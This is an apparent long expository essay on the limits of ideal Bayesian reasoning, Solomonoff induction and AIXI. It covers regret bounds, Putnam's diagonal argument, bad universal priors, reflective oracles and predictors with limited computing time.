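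Aaronson suggests that knowledge often consists of a method for answering a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. One can know a fast way to multiply without knowing a fast way to factor, which is why multiplication questions are easier. The ideal Bayesian has already done every calculation, so it changes its beliefs only when it receives new evidence. A limited reasoner can also change its beliefs by doing a calculation, and it has to choose which calculations to do. The ideal Bayesian never faces that choice, so it is no guide to making it.

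Ngo made a related complaint in a later essay, *Why I'm not a Bayesian*. Bayesians measure evidence in bits, where one bit rules out half of the possibilities. This works well for guessing a stranger's name. But if everyone with a doctorate in fundamental physics had contributed one usable bit, he wrote, physicists would have found a theory of quantum gravity many times over. A hundred bits are enough to pick one theory out of 2^100, but nobody has the list of theories. Most scientific work goes into constructing models, and Ngo thinks Bayesianism barely covers this. He now sees it as a special case of good reasoning, for situations where people have already constructed all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is true.

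Solomonoff induction avoids the problem by including every program. One commenter argued that it therefore handles models perfectly well, since a program is a model of the world and consists of bits. Ngo replied that most models also have parts that correspond to parts of the world. A weather model, for example, has a number for the air pressure over a particular town, which a forecaster can look up. Solomonoff's programs only have to produce the right output, so they may contain nothing that anybody could interpret.

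Another commenter thought Ngo was blaming the Bayesian framework for problems it was never meant to solve. He saw it as a language for stating and comparing hypotheses, which doesn't stop anyone from looking for better ones. This is a reasonable defence of Bayesianism as a way of comparing hypotheses, but it is less convincing as a defence of the ideal as a guide for limited reasoners, because finding the hypotheses is often the hardest part.

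### Carnot's engine and other limits

One reader of *Against strong bayesianism* defended the ideal by comparing it with the Carnot engine, an imaginary heat engine that is as efficient as the laws of physics allow. He wrote that you can't improve your car by writing thermodynamic equations on the engine casing, but a good engine designer will know about Carnot. He likewise expected good AI designers to know about Solomonoff induction.

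Nobody can build an engine that reaches Carnot's limit, but the limit is easy to calculate and useful to engineers. An engine that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and gives it off at a lower temperature T₂ can turn at most a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of the heat into work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a boiler at 500 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin, the limit is 40%. An engineer whose engine manages 25% knows there is some room for improvement, and that heating the boiler to 600 kelvin would raise the limit to 50%.

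A Carnot engine would also be a bad engine to copy, because it reaches its limit only by running infinitely slowly and so produces no power. In 1975 the physicists Frank Curzon and Boye Ahlborn studied a simple model of an engine that has to run at a useful speed. They found that its efficiency at maximum power is 1 − √(T₂/T₁), or about 23% for the first boiler. Their formula is as short as Carnot's, which suggests that a theory of limited reasoners could also be short and could yield advice that the unlimited theory doesn't.

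The comparison with Solomonoff induction is imperfect because nobody can calculate Solomonoff's probabilities exactly. A forecaster therefore can't tell how far her score is below the ideal. In smaller problems, such as guessing whether a coin is fair, she can calculate the exact Bayesian answer, so the comparison works better.

*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a 2025 essay, raises a more basic difficulty. It argues that if Bayesian reasoning were like a Carnot engine, no other method should be able to match it. Statisticians want their methods to approach the truth as data accumulate and to be calibrated, meaning that events given a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time. Some non-Bayesian methods guarantee calibration under weak assumptions, but a Bayesian with a badly chosen prior can report 95% ranges that contain the true value only 1% of the time and still expect to be well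 calibrated.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still not be much use, like someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days. The essay gives more credit to a group of results called complete class theorems. These show that, under certain conditions, for any method of making decisions there is a Bayesian one that does at least as well whatever the truth is. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because someone who ignores all the data and always estimates an unknown number as 7 may also be unbeatable in this sense. No other method does better when the number really is 7.

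The main difference between the two ideals seems to be that Carnot's limit applies to every engine working between two given temperatures, while the Bayesian ideal is best on average, where the average depends on the prior. A person with a different prior could therefore do better in the actual world, so anyone who uses the Bayesian ideal as a standard has to defend its prior as well.

Another commenter on Ngo's essay disputed his claim that we shouldn't expect to learn much from an operation that only looks like thinking "in the infinite limit". The commenter argued sarcastically that, by this reasoning, we should give up thermodynamics, which treats matter as if it had infinitely many particles, stop judging algorithms by their running time on large inputs, and stop pretending that we can learn anything about real numbers from a computer's rounded arithmetic. These are good examples, and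 Ngo admitted that he had no general rule for telling useful abstractions from useless ones.

Other limits are misleading. Matrix multiplication was again the counterexample in the discussion, and a rough calculation shows why nobody uses the record-holding methods. Suppose one method takes n³ steps to multiply two n × n matrices and another takes a billion times n^2.37. The second is faster only when n^0.63 is greater than a billion, so each matrix must have more than about 190 trillion rows. Such a matrix would have nearly 4 × 10^28 entries, far too many for any computer to store. Someone who knew only which method is faster in the limit would therefore choose the slower one for every matrix a computer could hold.

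Thermodynamics is safe to use because physicists know how small the error is. A typical total over N molecules varies randomly by roughly one part in √N. For a litre of air, which contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, that is less than one part in a hundred billion. The corresponding error for Solomonoff induction can be large and stay large for a long time. In the earlier toy case with two programs, a computer that ran every program for up to 10^29 steps was still certain of a bit that the ideal gave a probability of 0.8.

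The argument from unlimited to limited reasoners also has a gap. Even if a brute-force version of Solomonoff induction can match any rival with a fixed amount of computing power when given enough of its own, it may not match that rival when both have the same amount. Even somebody with an enormous computer would usually do better to use methods that discard bad hypotheses early, and those methods look more like intelligence than brute-force search does.

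### Trying to be more Bayesian

Ngo's second objection takes the form of a dialogue between Bob, a Bayesian, and Alice, who takes everything he says literally. Bob tells her that she can't be exactly Bayesian with a finite brain, but that trying to be more like an ideal Bayesian will improve her beliefs. Alice tries to follow his advice, with these results:

| What the ideal Bayesian does | What Bob tells Alice |
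|---|---|
| never updates on old evidence | do update on it, because you haven't worked out all its consequences |
| describes the whole universe in each hypothesis | don't try, it's far too hard |
| has perfectly precise probabilities | rough ones are nearly always good enough |
| is certain of the evidence it has received | don't be |
| gains nothing by making predictions in advance | make them, because they stop you from fooling yourself afterwards |

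By the end, Bob only recommends that Alice update on new evidence, think of her beliefs as probabilities and start from base rates (how often things of the relevant kind usually happen). Alice says that people who reject Bayesianism recommend most of this too. Ngo concludes that each piece of advice should be judged on its own merits. He thinks deriving all the advice from an ideal "provides an illusion of objectivity".

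Some readers thought Bob had nothing to be embarrassed about. Most of his answers follow from the ideal together with the fact that thinking takes time. One reader also described how the ideal had helped him at work. While looking at a large corporation's spelling and grammar checker, he realised that its scattered code was multiplying a prior by the strength of the evidence. Two exponents in the calculation had different values, and he couldn't think of a good reason for that. He looked into how his colleagues had chosen them and found that some of the test data had also been used to train the program. They fixed the test, made the exponents equal and got better results. This is only one anecdote, and any statistician would recognise the mistake, but nobody had noticed it until someone asked how the program differed from the ideal. Exact Bayesian updating would require both exponents to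 be 1, and the final ones still weren't, so the ideal helped him find a fault even though the program didn't fully match it.

Alice's difficulties are an example of what economists call the problem of the second best. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if an economy can't meet one of the conditions for an ideal outcome, meeting the others may no longer be the best policy. For example, breaking up a monopoly normally helps consumers, because competing firms produce more and charge less. But if the monopoly pollutes a river and no one can stop the pollution, the extra production may do more harm than good. Similarly, an ideal Bayesian doesn't need to make predictions in advance because it has no biases. If Alice stopped making them but couldn't get rid of her biases, she would be worse off.

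A small numerical example shows when moving towards the ideal helps. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.6 to a statement A and 0.6 to its opposite, not-A. Her probabilities are incoherent, since they should add up to 1. We can score her by squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between her probabilities and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one). Lower scores are better. If A is true, she scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and she scores the same if A is false.

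| Probability of A | Probability of not-A | Score if A is true | Score if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.32 |

If she moves to 0.5 and 0.5, her score improves whether or not A is true. If she moves to 0.4 and 0.6, she is also coherent, but her score gets much worse if A is true. Moving to 0.55 and 0.55 or to 0.5 and 0.6 removes half of her incoherence, since both pairs add up to 1.1, but only the first move is certain to improve her score.

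The philosopher Julia Staffel used this kind of reasoning to defend approximation in her 2019 book *Unsettled Thoughts*. She measures a thinker's incoherence by the distance from the thinker's probabilities to the nearest coherent set. Under suitable measures of distance and accuracy, a thinker who moves straight towards that set becomes more accurate whatever the truth is. The thinker also becomes harder to exploit. Someone who gives A and its negation probabilities of 0.6 each would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A is true and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A is false. She would spend $1.20 and be sure to get back only $1. With probabilities of 0.55 each, she would lose 10 cents instead of 20.

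This answers the complaint in *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* that coherence is brittle because the usual arguments for it apply only to people who are perfectly coherent. Partial coherence can have guaranteed benefits too, so the second-best problem doesn't mean that every step towards the ideal risks making things worse, though the direction of the step matters. The right direction is easy to find for two statements, where one subtracts the same amount from each probability, but for many logically connected statements, finding it can take more computation than anyone has. *Some issues with Bayesian epistemology*, an essay on these computational problems, adds that working out how much thought a question deserves also takes thought.

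The benefits of coherence may be small, too. Going from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5 improves the score by only 0.02. Suppose someone looks into the matter and gives 0.9 to A and 0.2 to not-A. Her probabilities are as incoherent as 0.55 and 0.55, since both pairs add up to 1.1. But if A is true she scores 0.05, where lower is better, while a coherent person who knows nothing and gives 0.5 to each scores 0.5. A person with an hour to spare will often gain more by looking for evidence than by making her probabilities coherent.

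### What to expect of a limited reasoner

Philosophers also disagree about whether the ideal is the right standard for judging people. Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* reviews an exchange between Jennifer Carr and David Thorstad. Carr (2022) defends ideal epistemology, the study of what a perfectly rational thinker with unlimited computing power would believe. Thorstad (2024) defends bounded rationality, which judges thinkers by what they are able to do.

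Most people would excuse someone for failing to memorise a million data points, but not for implicit bias or delusional reasoning, even if she couldn't help it. Carr thinks that only convention makes the first a limitation and the others faults, and that no choice of which limitations to excuse is better than all the others. An ideal theory doesn't have to make that choice, so its standards are the same for everybody.

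Thorstad replies that there is a principled line between facts about a thinker's cognitive architecture, which stays the same over time, and other facts about her. The capacity of her working memory is part of that architecture, but the beliefs that happen to be in it today are not. On his view, only architectural limits change what it is rational for her to do. This lets him keep the principle that people ought to do only what they can do, which Carr abandons in ideal epistemology. Thorstad accepts that the standard therefore varies from one thinker to another.

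Lopez-Wild objects to the ideal standard because everyone fails it. It classes both a careful planner and a person who makes major decisions by reading tea leaves as irrational, and the theory does not explain the difference between them in any interesting way. Staffel's measure of incoherence could rank them the wrong way round, because the tea-leaf reader may have perfectly coherent probabilities while the planner has made a few slips in arithmetic. Explaining why the planner is better requires judging the quality of her assumptions and evidence as well as her coherence.

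Lopez-Wild proposes a standard between Carr's and Thorstad's, called computable Bayesian epistemology. It keeps the Bayesian rules but applies them only to thinkers whose beliefs could be calculated by some computer program given unlimited time and memory. It is the same for every thinker, as Carr wanted, and requires nothing that no program could do.

Its main result concerns lotteries with infinitely many tickets, such as one that picks a whole number, with every number equally likely. Each number must have probability 0, because any larger value, added up over infinitely many numbers, would exceed 1. Yet the probability that some number wins is 1. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought that a rational person could have such beliefs. These beliefs violate countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate outcomes must add up to the probability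 that one of them happens. De Finetti required probabilities to add up this way only for finitely many outcomes.

Lopez-Wild proves that no program can calculate probabilities like de Finetti's, at least in the standard settings the theorem covers, because a program has to start answering before it has read an infinite amount of input. Suppose we describe a set of numbers to it piece by piece, and so far we have listed 1 to 1,000. The right answer is 1 if the set turns out to contain every number, and 0 if it stops at 1,000. The program can't wait forever, and any answer it gives will be badly wrong for one of the two sets. Lopez-Wild concludes that a limited thinker with coherent beliefs has to obey countable additivity, so it makes no sense to recommend de Finetti's weaker rule to anyone.

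The theorem settles part of an old dispute, but it concerns bets on an infinite lottery, which few people will ever need to make. The proposal also still treats any computation that would eventually finish as possible, even factoring a 2,048-bit number by trial division. A more serious problem is that no program can carry out Bayesian updating for every computable probability distribution. Lopez-Wild cites a proof of this but leaves open what a limited thinker should do instead.

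A stricter standard doesn't have to depend on the details of each thinker's brain. Aaronson describes a short list of axioms that Alan Cobham published in 1965 for functions that can be computed efficiently. The axioms don't mention a machine or a time limit, but the smallest set of functions that satisfies them is exactly the set that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Under one axiom, if two functions are efficient, so is applying one after the other. Combining efficient functions this way never produces a reasoner that can compute everything. A Bayesian epistemology built on Cobham's functions could be as general as Lopez-Wild's, and it wouldn't require anyone to factor a 2,048-bit number unless somebody found a fast way to do it.

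## What is proved about the ideal predictor

Ngo and his critics argued about whether limited reasoners should imitate the ideal, and mostly assumed that the ideal predicts well. Mathematicians have proved that it does, in a specific sense, and the main proof is only a few lines long. They have also proved that no computer program can have the same guarantee, and that the guarantee largely disappears when the predictor is turned into an agent such as AIXI.

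### A limit on regret

Take any list of predictors, each of which gives a probability to every string of bits. Give predictor number i a positive weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The mixture of these predictors gives a string x the probability

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …

where νᵢ(x) is the probability that predictor i gives it. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, and ξ(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x). Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

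−log ξ(x) ≤ −log νᵢ(x) − log wᵢ

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, so the negative logarithm of that probability is the total log loss. The mixture's regret against predictor i is therefore at most −log wᵢ bits.

In Solomonoff induction, a competing predictor that takes 1,000 bits to specify has a weight of 2^(−1,000), so its total log loss can be at most 1,000 bits lower than the ideal predictor's, however long the data. Averaged over a million binary observations, that is at most a thousandth of a bit per forecast. The bound is nearly useless for the first thousand observations, because a predictor that always gave each outcome a probability of one half would lose only 1,000 bits.

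The proof makes no assumption about where the data come from. Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show in advance that induction will succeed, but hoped to show that it succeeds whenever any method does.

The result depends on log loss, which lets an uncertain forecaster hedge. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that it fails when a predictor must name the next bit and is scored by its mistakes. An opponent who knows the predictor's method can make every guess wrong by always supplying the other bit. On the same data, either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 would be right at least half the time. Such data seem unlikely to occur naturally, because an opponent would need the ideal predictor's incomputable probabilities to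 construct them.

A stronger result holds if the data come from a random process whose probabilities some program computes. Nobody can expect to beat a forecaster who uses the true probabilities. If the program for them is K bits long, the ideal predictor's expected extra loss compared with that forecaster is at most K bits. A standard inequality converts extra log loss into errors in the probabilities themselves, which gives the convergence bound that Solomonoff published in 1978:

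Σ E[(M(1|x) − μ(1|x))²] ≤ ½ K ln 2 ≈ 0.35 K

Here M(1|x) is the ideal predictor's probability that the next bit is 1 after data x, μ(1|x) is the true probability, E is the average over the data the process could produce, and the sum covers infinitely many forecasts. Since the total is finite, the errors shrink to zero with probability 1. For a 1,000-bit process, the total is at most 347. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so on average at most about 35,000 forecasts can be off by 0.1 or more.

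If the process involves no chance, the ideal predictor favours the wrong bit at most K times. Each time it does so, it has given the right bit a probability of at most one half, which adds at least 1 bit to its loss, and its total loss is at most K bits.

These bounds limit the number of errors but not when they happen. A short program can print a trillion 0s followed by 1s forever. After the trillionth 0, the ideal predictor will be almost sure that another is coming.

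### Putnam's argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument in 1963 that no computer program could be a universal predictor. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formal logic of induction. Putnam thought that such a logic should eventually pick up every pattern that a computer could generate, and that a computer should be able to carry it out. He showed that no method can do both. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof:

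1. Take any computable predictor.
2. Calculate its probability that the first bit is 1. If this is more than one half, make the first bit 0. Otherwise make it 1.
3. Give the predictor the bits so far, calculate its next forecast, and again choose a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. Continue forever.
4. The resulting sequence is computable, because a program can run the predictor and apply the rule in step 2.
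5. The predictor loses at least 1 bit on every forecast, while a rival that uses the program in step 4 loses nothing. The predictor's regret therefore grows without limit.

Laplace's rule, an old method for predicting coin tosses, shows how bad the failure can be. It gives the next bit a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1, where n is the number of bits so far and s is the number of 1s among them. Each bit in the sequence is the one the rule considers less likely, or 1 if there is a tie. The rule starts at one half, so the first bit is 1. It then gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, so the second bit is 0. This returns the forecast to one half, and the sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. The pattern is easy to spot, but Laplace's rule predicts it worse than a method that always gives each outcome a probability of one half.

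A programmer could add alternating sequences to the predictor's hypotheses. The improved predictor would still be a program, so the same steps would produce another sequence that it fails to predict. Ebtekar and colleagues note that the successful rival takes only about as long to run as the predictor it outperforms.

A mixture of all computable predictors learns every computable pattern, so it can't be computable. The difficulty is in listing the predictors. Some programs never give an answer on some inputs, and no procedure can list all the programs that always answer, and only those. Suppose a procedure could list every computable function f₁, f₂, f₃, … that gives an answer for every whole number. Then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and always give an answer, but it would differ from every function on the list.

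### Probabilities approached from below

Solomonoff's 1964 paper proposed several kinds of mixture, and around 1970 the mathematician Leonid Levin made the theory rigorous. The solution was to keep the programs that may stop responding, since a computer can list all programs if it doesn't have to remove the faulty ones. It can run them in parallel, giving each more and more time, and add a program's weight to the total for x when that program prints x. The total never falls and approaches M(x) from below. Putnam's argument doesn't rule out a universal member of this larger class, and M is one.

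However, nobody can tell how far the total still has to rise. M is also not quite a probability, because some programs print x and then nothing more. These programs count towards x but not towards x0 or x1, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x).

A more serious problem is that a forecast is a ratio, M(x1) divided by M(x), and a ratio of two rising numbers can go up or down. Suppose the programs found so far that print x have a total weight of 0.010, and those that continue with a 1 account for 0.009 of it. The forecast is 0.9. If the computer later finds more programs with a total weight of 0.010, all of which continue with a 0, the forecast falls to 0.009/0.020, or 0.45.

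Sterkenburg proves that no calculation can approach the predictor's forecasts from below. If one could, a program could write 1s until the rising estimate of the probability of another 1 passed one half. This would happen eventually, because the predictor learns every computable pattern, including a sequence of 1s. The program would then write a 0 and repeat the process forever. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet the predictor would expect a 1 every time a 0 came, so it would never learn the pattern.

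Anyone who wants to use M must therefore decide when to stop calculating. If a computer could follow her stopping rule, she is using a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no computer could follow the rule, it is misleading to call M usable on the grounds that a computer can approximate it. Widening the class of permitted methods again doesn't help, because a version of Putnam's argument holds at each higher level of incomputability.

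M can also predict much worse than other methods that are computable only in the limit. Ebtekar and colleagues describe one that calculates M's forecasts precisely enough to predict the sequence that Putnam's steps construct against M. They don't regard it as a practical rival, because the time it needs grows faster than any computable function.

Sterkenburg argues that M fails both of Putnam's requirements, although some people see it as the best compromise between them. If the requirements are real ones, he says, we should conclude that there is no universal prediction method. If we give up computability, we can instead use the plain mixture of all computable probability distributions, which is simpler than M, also learns every computable pattern, and gives probabilities that add up to one.

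### Two machines and Neth's dilemma

The ideal predictor's forecasts also depend on the choice of universal machine. If a translator of c bits lets one machine run another's programs, the first machine's predictor has a regret of at most c bits against the second's, by the same reasoning as before. But c has no upper limit. Ebtekar and colleagues note that, for strings of any fixed length, one can choose a machine whose predictor distributes its probability over them in almost any way.

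Defenders reply that the choice of machine matters less as more data arrive. If a computable random process generates the data, two ideal predictors built on different machines will almost certainly converge on the same forecasts, because both converge on the true probabilities. But Sterkenburg points out that, for any two such predictors, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge.

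The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that two defenses of the ideal predictor conflict. Its defenders recommend computable approximations when critics object that nobody can compute it, and appeal to the proof that predictors based on different machines converge when critics object that the choice of machine is arbitrary. But that proof requires a predictor that gives some weight to every computable process. No computable approximation does so, and two approximations based on different machines may therefore disagree forever.

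For instance, one machine might have a short program for the alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so that an approximation with a modest cap on length includes it. On another machine the program might be too long for the cap, leaving only programs that treat each bit as a coin flip. Given this sequence, the first approximation would become certain of each bit, while the second would keep giving it a probability near one half. Raising the caps as more data arrive would fix this example, but a computer that raises its caps on a schedule is still running a single computable predictor, so there will be other patterns that it never learns.

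### How a bad machine can ruin AIXI

The choice of machine is a far more serious problem for AIXI than for Solomonoff induction. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter constructed universal machines that make AIXI behave however one likes. They described their results about Hutter's own theory as entirely negative.

One of Leike and Hutter's constructions gives AIXI a "dogmatic" prior. It starts with any computable policy, meaning a rule for selecting actions, such as always doing nothing. It then adds an environment that behaves as AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever does anything else, it receives zero reward forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. The dogmatic prior gives this hell environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε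 is a small number. It is a legitimate universal prior because it still gives some weight to every computable environment.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the highest possible reward is 1. After rescaling, the agent gives the hell environment a probability of about 99%, so disobeying the policy has an expected reward of less than 0.01. The agent will obey as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01. While it obeys, the two environments produce identical observations, so their relative weights never change and experience can't correct the agent's belief. A predictor doesn't have this problem, because it receives the next bit regardless of its forecast.

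A dogmatic AIXI can fail even at predicting sequences. If it earns 1 for each correct bit and the policy gets only every third bit right, the agent will keep following the policy and earn an average of 1/3 per bit, although random guessing would earn 1/2. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this failure, because the threat of future punishment does not deter it.

Another construction makes every policy optimal for an AIXI agent that lives for m steps and has two possible actions. The machine reads the first m bits of each program as instructions to swap some of the agent's actions for their opposites. Every pattern of swaps has the same weight, so the agent expects the same reward whatever it does.

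These results undermine most of the reasons that people had given for calling AIXI optimal:

| Claimed property | What it means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one | every policy has it |
| Highest Legg–Hutter score | best average reward over all computable environments, with simple ones counting for more | depends on the machine |
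| Strong asymptotic optimality | performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment | no policy has it |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | the same, but averaged over time | possible with extra exploration, but AIXI lacks it |

The result about Pareto optimality is easy to prove. Suppose a rival policy first differs from yours after some series of observations. Some computable environment produces those observations, then gives full reward forever to a policy that makes your choice and no reward to one that makes the rival's. Your policy does better there, so the rival can't be at least as good in every environment.

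An AIXI built on one machine can have a Legg–Hutter score close to the minimum when another machine supplies the weights. With weights from a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. The score can still serve as a standard once people agree on a machine, but the theory doesn't specify which one.

An obvious response is to exclude unnatural machines. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify natural ones by letting machines imitate each other at random, with easier imitations more likely, and looking for a stable long-run distribution, but no such distribution exists. One could instead require short translations to and from a reference machine, but someone would have to choose the reference, and dogmatic machines might still qualify. In the example above, the dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra bits to run a program written for the ordinary one, and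 the translation in the other direction is short if the policy is short.

Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent that uses added exploration to achieve weak asymptotic optimality whatever the machine. To do so, it has to try actions that it predicts are very likely to be damaging or dangerous. An agent can also meet the criterion by falling into a trap, where it performs as well as possible because nothing it does makes any difference.

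### A world that contains the reasoner

AIXI considers every environment that a program can generate, but AIXI itself is not computable, so its hypotheses do not include an environment containing a second AIXI. That environment has weight w = 0, which makes −log w infinite, so the regret bound guarantees nothing. Game theorists call the condition that fails here a "grain of truth", which requires a reasoner to give the actual world some positive weight.

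Suppose two Bayesian agents play a game, and each has a list of policies that the other might be following. For each list to include the other agent's actual policy, the lists have to be rich enough to contain the policies that agents using those same lists would choose. Adding an agent's current policy to the other's list doesn't ensure this. If we add the first agent's policy to the second agent's list, the second agent's predictions change, and so may its best policy. If we then add this new policy to the first agent's list, the first agent's best policy may change too.

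Researchers found a way to do this in 2015 with reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, such as whether a program will print 1 with a probability greater than one half. It may answer at random when the probability is exactly one half, which prevents a contradiction. Otherwise, a program could query the oracle about itself and make either answer wrong by printing 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. With random answers, the oracle can say yes half the time, so the program prints 1 half the time and neither answer is wrong.

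*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this solution to agents that model themselves as part of the world. AIXI predicts what it will observe after each possible action, but treats its own choices as coming from outside the world it predicts. An embedded agent predicts both its actions and its observations, using hypotheses about whole universes, including its own behaviour.

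The new predictor, the reflective universal inductor, is a mixture over programs that can query an oracle about the mixture's own forecasts. A program can check whether the probability that the next bit is 1, after a given history, is greater than some number p. By repeating the query with different values of p, it can find the forecast to any desired precision. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent oracle of this kind exists and that the inductor's forecasts almost certainly converge to the truth in any universe generated by one of these programs, including universes that contain agents using the same inductor.

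This restores the grain of truth, but not computability. The proof doesn't require that a computer could run or even approximate the oracle, and the same prior may have several inductors. The proof also requires programs to fix a limit on their oracle queries before making any, so agents built this way can plan only a set number of steps ahead. Reflective oracles allow planning without such a limit, but they must arbitrarily assign the probability lost to unresponsive programs to 0 or 1.

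Meulemans and colleagues also show that embedded agents can cooperate in games where, under ordinary game theory, they should not. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about its twin's, so it expects its twin to cooperate if it does. This result depends on evidential decision theory, a contested view on which an agent should choose the action that would be the best news about the world. One could fix the self-reference problem without accepting that view.

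### Whether short programs deserve more weight

Supporters of Solomonoff induction often present it as a justification of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg doubts this, because the proofs don't depend on giving shorter programs more weight. The regret bound requires only that each rival has some positive weight. One could give a very long program a weight of one half, and the predictor would still learn every computable pattern.

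He also cites a theorem about writing programs by tossing a coin. The coin is usually fair, so all 10-bit programs are equally likely. If the coin instead lands on 1 seven times in ten, a program of ten 1s has a probability of about 0.03 and a program of ten 0s about 0.000006, although their lengths are the same. Yet with suitable universal machines, the biased coin produces exactly the same set of ideal predictors as the fair one. Describing these predictors as favouring short programs is therefore optional.

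Some bias is unavoidable, since infinitely many positive weights can add up to 1 only if they shrink towards zero. Most hypotheses therefore have to start out very improbable. But the theorems don't determine which ones, and the choice matters a great deal when data is limited.

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that simplicity alone is too vague to justify a prior, and that learning requires a bias. To illustrate the need for a bias, they imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed response to every possible test. The creatures face a test each day, and only those that respond correctly survive. If the original population contains every possible set of responses in equal numbers, the survivors of three tests will do no better than chance on a new fourth test. Evolution can't create a useful bias from a population that starts without one. Past success at learning can't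 justify a bias either, because deciding how to learn from past problems is itself a learning problem.

They propose measuring length from an "information vantage point", which is everything the learner can already consult. The text of *Hamlet* is long if you have to write it out, shorter as a compressed file, and shorter still as a command to download it. For someone who knows the play by heart, "Text of Hamlet" is enough. In their version of Solomonoff induction, programs can read a tape q holding this information, so a program can be short by reading what it needs from q instead of containing it.

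This gives a more informative regret bound. Write M^q for the ideal predictor with access to q, and M^(p,q) for the same predictor with access to a rival's code p as well. Apart from a fixed constant, the regret of M^q against the rival on data x is at most

log [ M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x) ]

This is the number of bits that reading the rival's code would save in encoding x. If reading the code would raise the probability of the data from 2^(−5,000) to 2^(−4,800), the rival can win by only about 200 bits, even if its code is a billion bits long. The original bound would allow a billion. Code full of random numbers, for example, is very long but usually contains no information about the data.

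A companion theorem shows that if a program of r bits uses q and random numbers to write a predictor, the predictor's code contains on average at most about r bits of information about the data beyond what q contains. So if an engineer's thinking is a computable process that starts from q, we shouldn't expect her to invent a predictor that does much better than M^q.

The proposal partly answers the objection about universal machines. Anyone who picks a machine after seeing the data is using information the learner didn't have, so the comparison is unfair. But Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that when the tape holds a finite amount of information, their predictor is ordinary Solomonoff induction on a different universal machine. They add a reason to choose that machine, which is that it represents what the learner knows. People still have to agree on a basic machine to read the tape, though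 the choice has little effect if that machine can run the others with short translators.

It also matters whether past data count as evidence or are only supplied on the tape for reference. After a long run of 0s, a predictor that treats them as the beginning of the sequence is almost certain that the next bit is 0. A predictor that starts afresh with the 0s on its tape still gives a 1 at least some fixed probability, however long the run, because it has to allow for rival predictors that will be judged only on the new data. Starting afresh gives a separate regret bound for each new task, but the allowed regret adds up over many tasks, so treating everything as one long sequence is better for minimizing total loss.

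Ebtekar and colleagues think M^q can guide the design of AI systems. For example, image classifiers sometimes use water in the background to tell water birds from land birds. If M^q would avoid this mistake after seeing the same training pictures, a better algorithm might avoid it too; if not, the designers need to supply more information. The distinction is sensible, but nobody can calculate what M^q would do with a set of photographs.

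Sterkenburg's strongest objection to the ideal therefore still applies to the new version. The ideal's special merit is that it eventually learns every computable pattern, and no computable approximation does. The theorems don't show which approximation will do better on the next thousand observations.

The new theory also sets no limit on computation in its definition of what a learner can reach. A method counts as accessible if a short program would eventually find it, even if the search would take longer than the age of the universe. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that even Plato might have arrived at the transformer, the design behind most current language models, if he could have computed without limit. They leave versions with a time limit to future work.

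## What is proved about predictors with limited time

The ideal predictor's regret against a rival is at most the length of the rival's program, so it soon learns any sequence that a short program prints. A predictor with limited time has no such guarantee, because some short programs run quickly and print sequences that, as far as anyone knows, no real computer could learn to predict.

### A million bits from a short program

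A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of JAX, a machine learning library that makes random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key. Suppose a generator of this kind takes about 2,000 bits to write down, has a 128-bit seed and prints a million bits in under a second.

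The generator and its seed together form a program of about 2,128 bits. The ideal predictor therefore loses at most about 2,100 bits, plus a constant that depends on the universal machine. Nearly all of the loss comes in roughly the first 2,000 bits, when the program that copies coin tosses to its output has more weight than the generator and the forecasts stay near one half. Each new bit of data halves the copying program's weight but leaves the weight of the generator with the right seed unchanged, so soon after that point the forecasts are almost certain, and correct.

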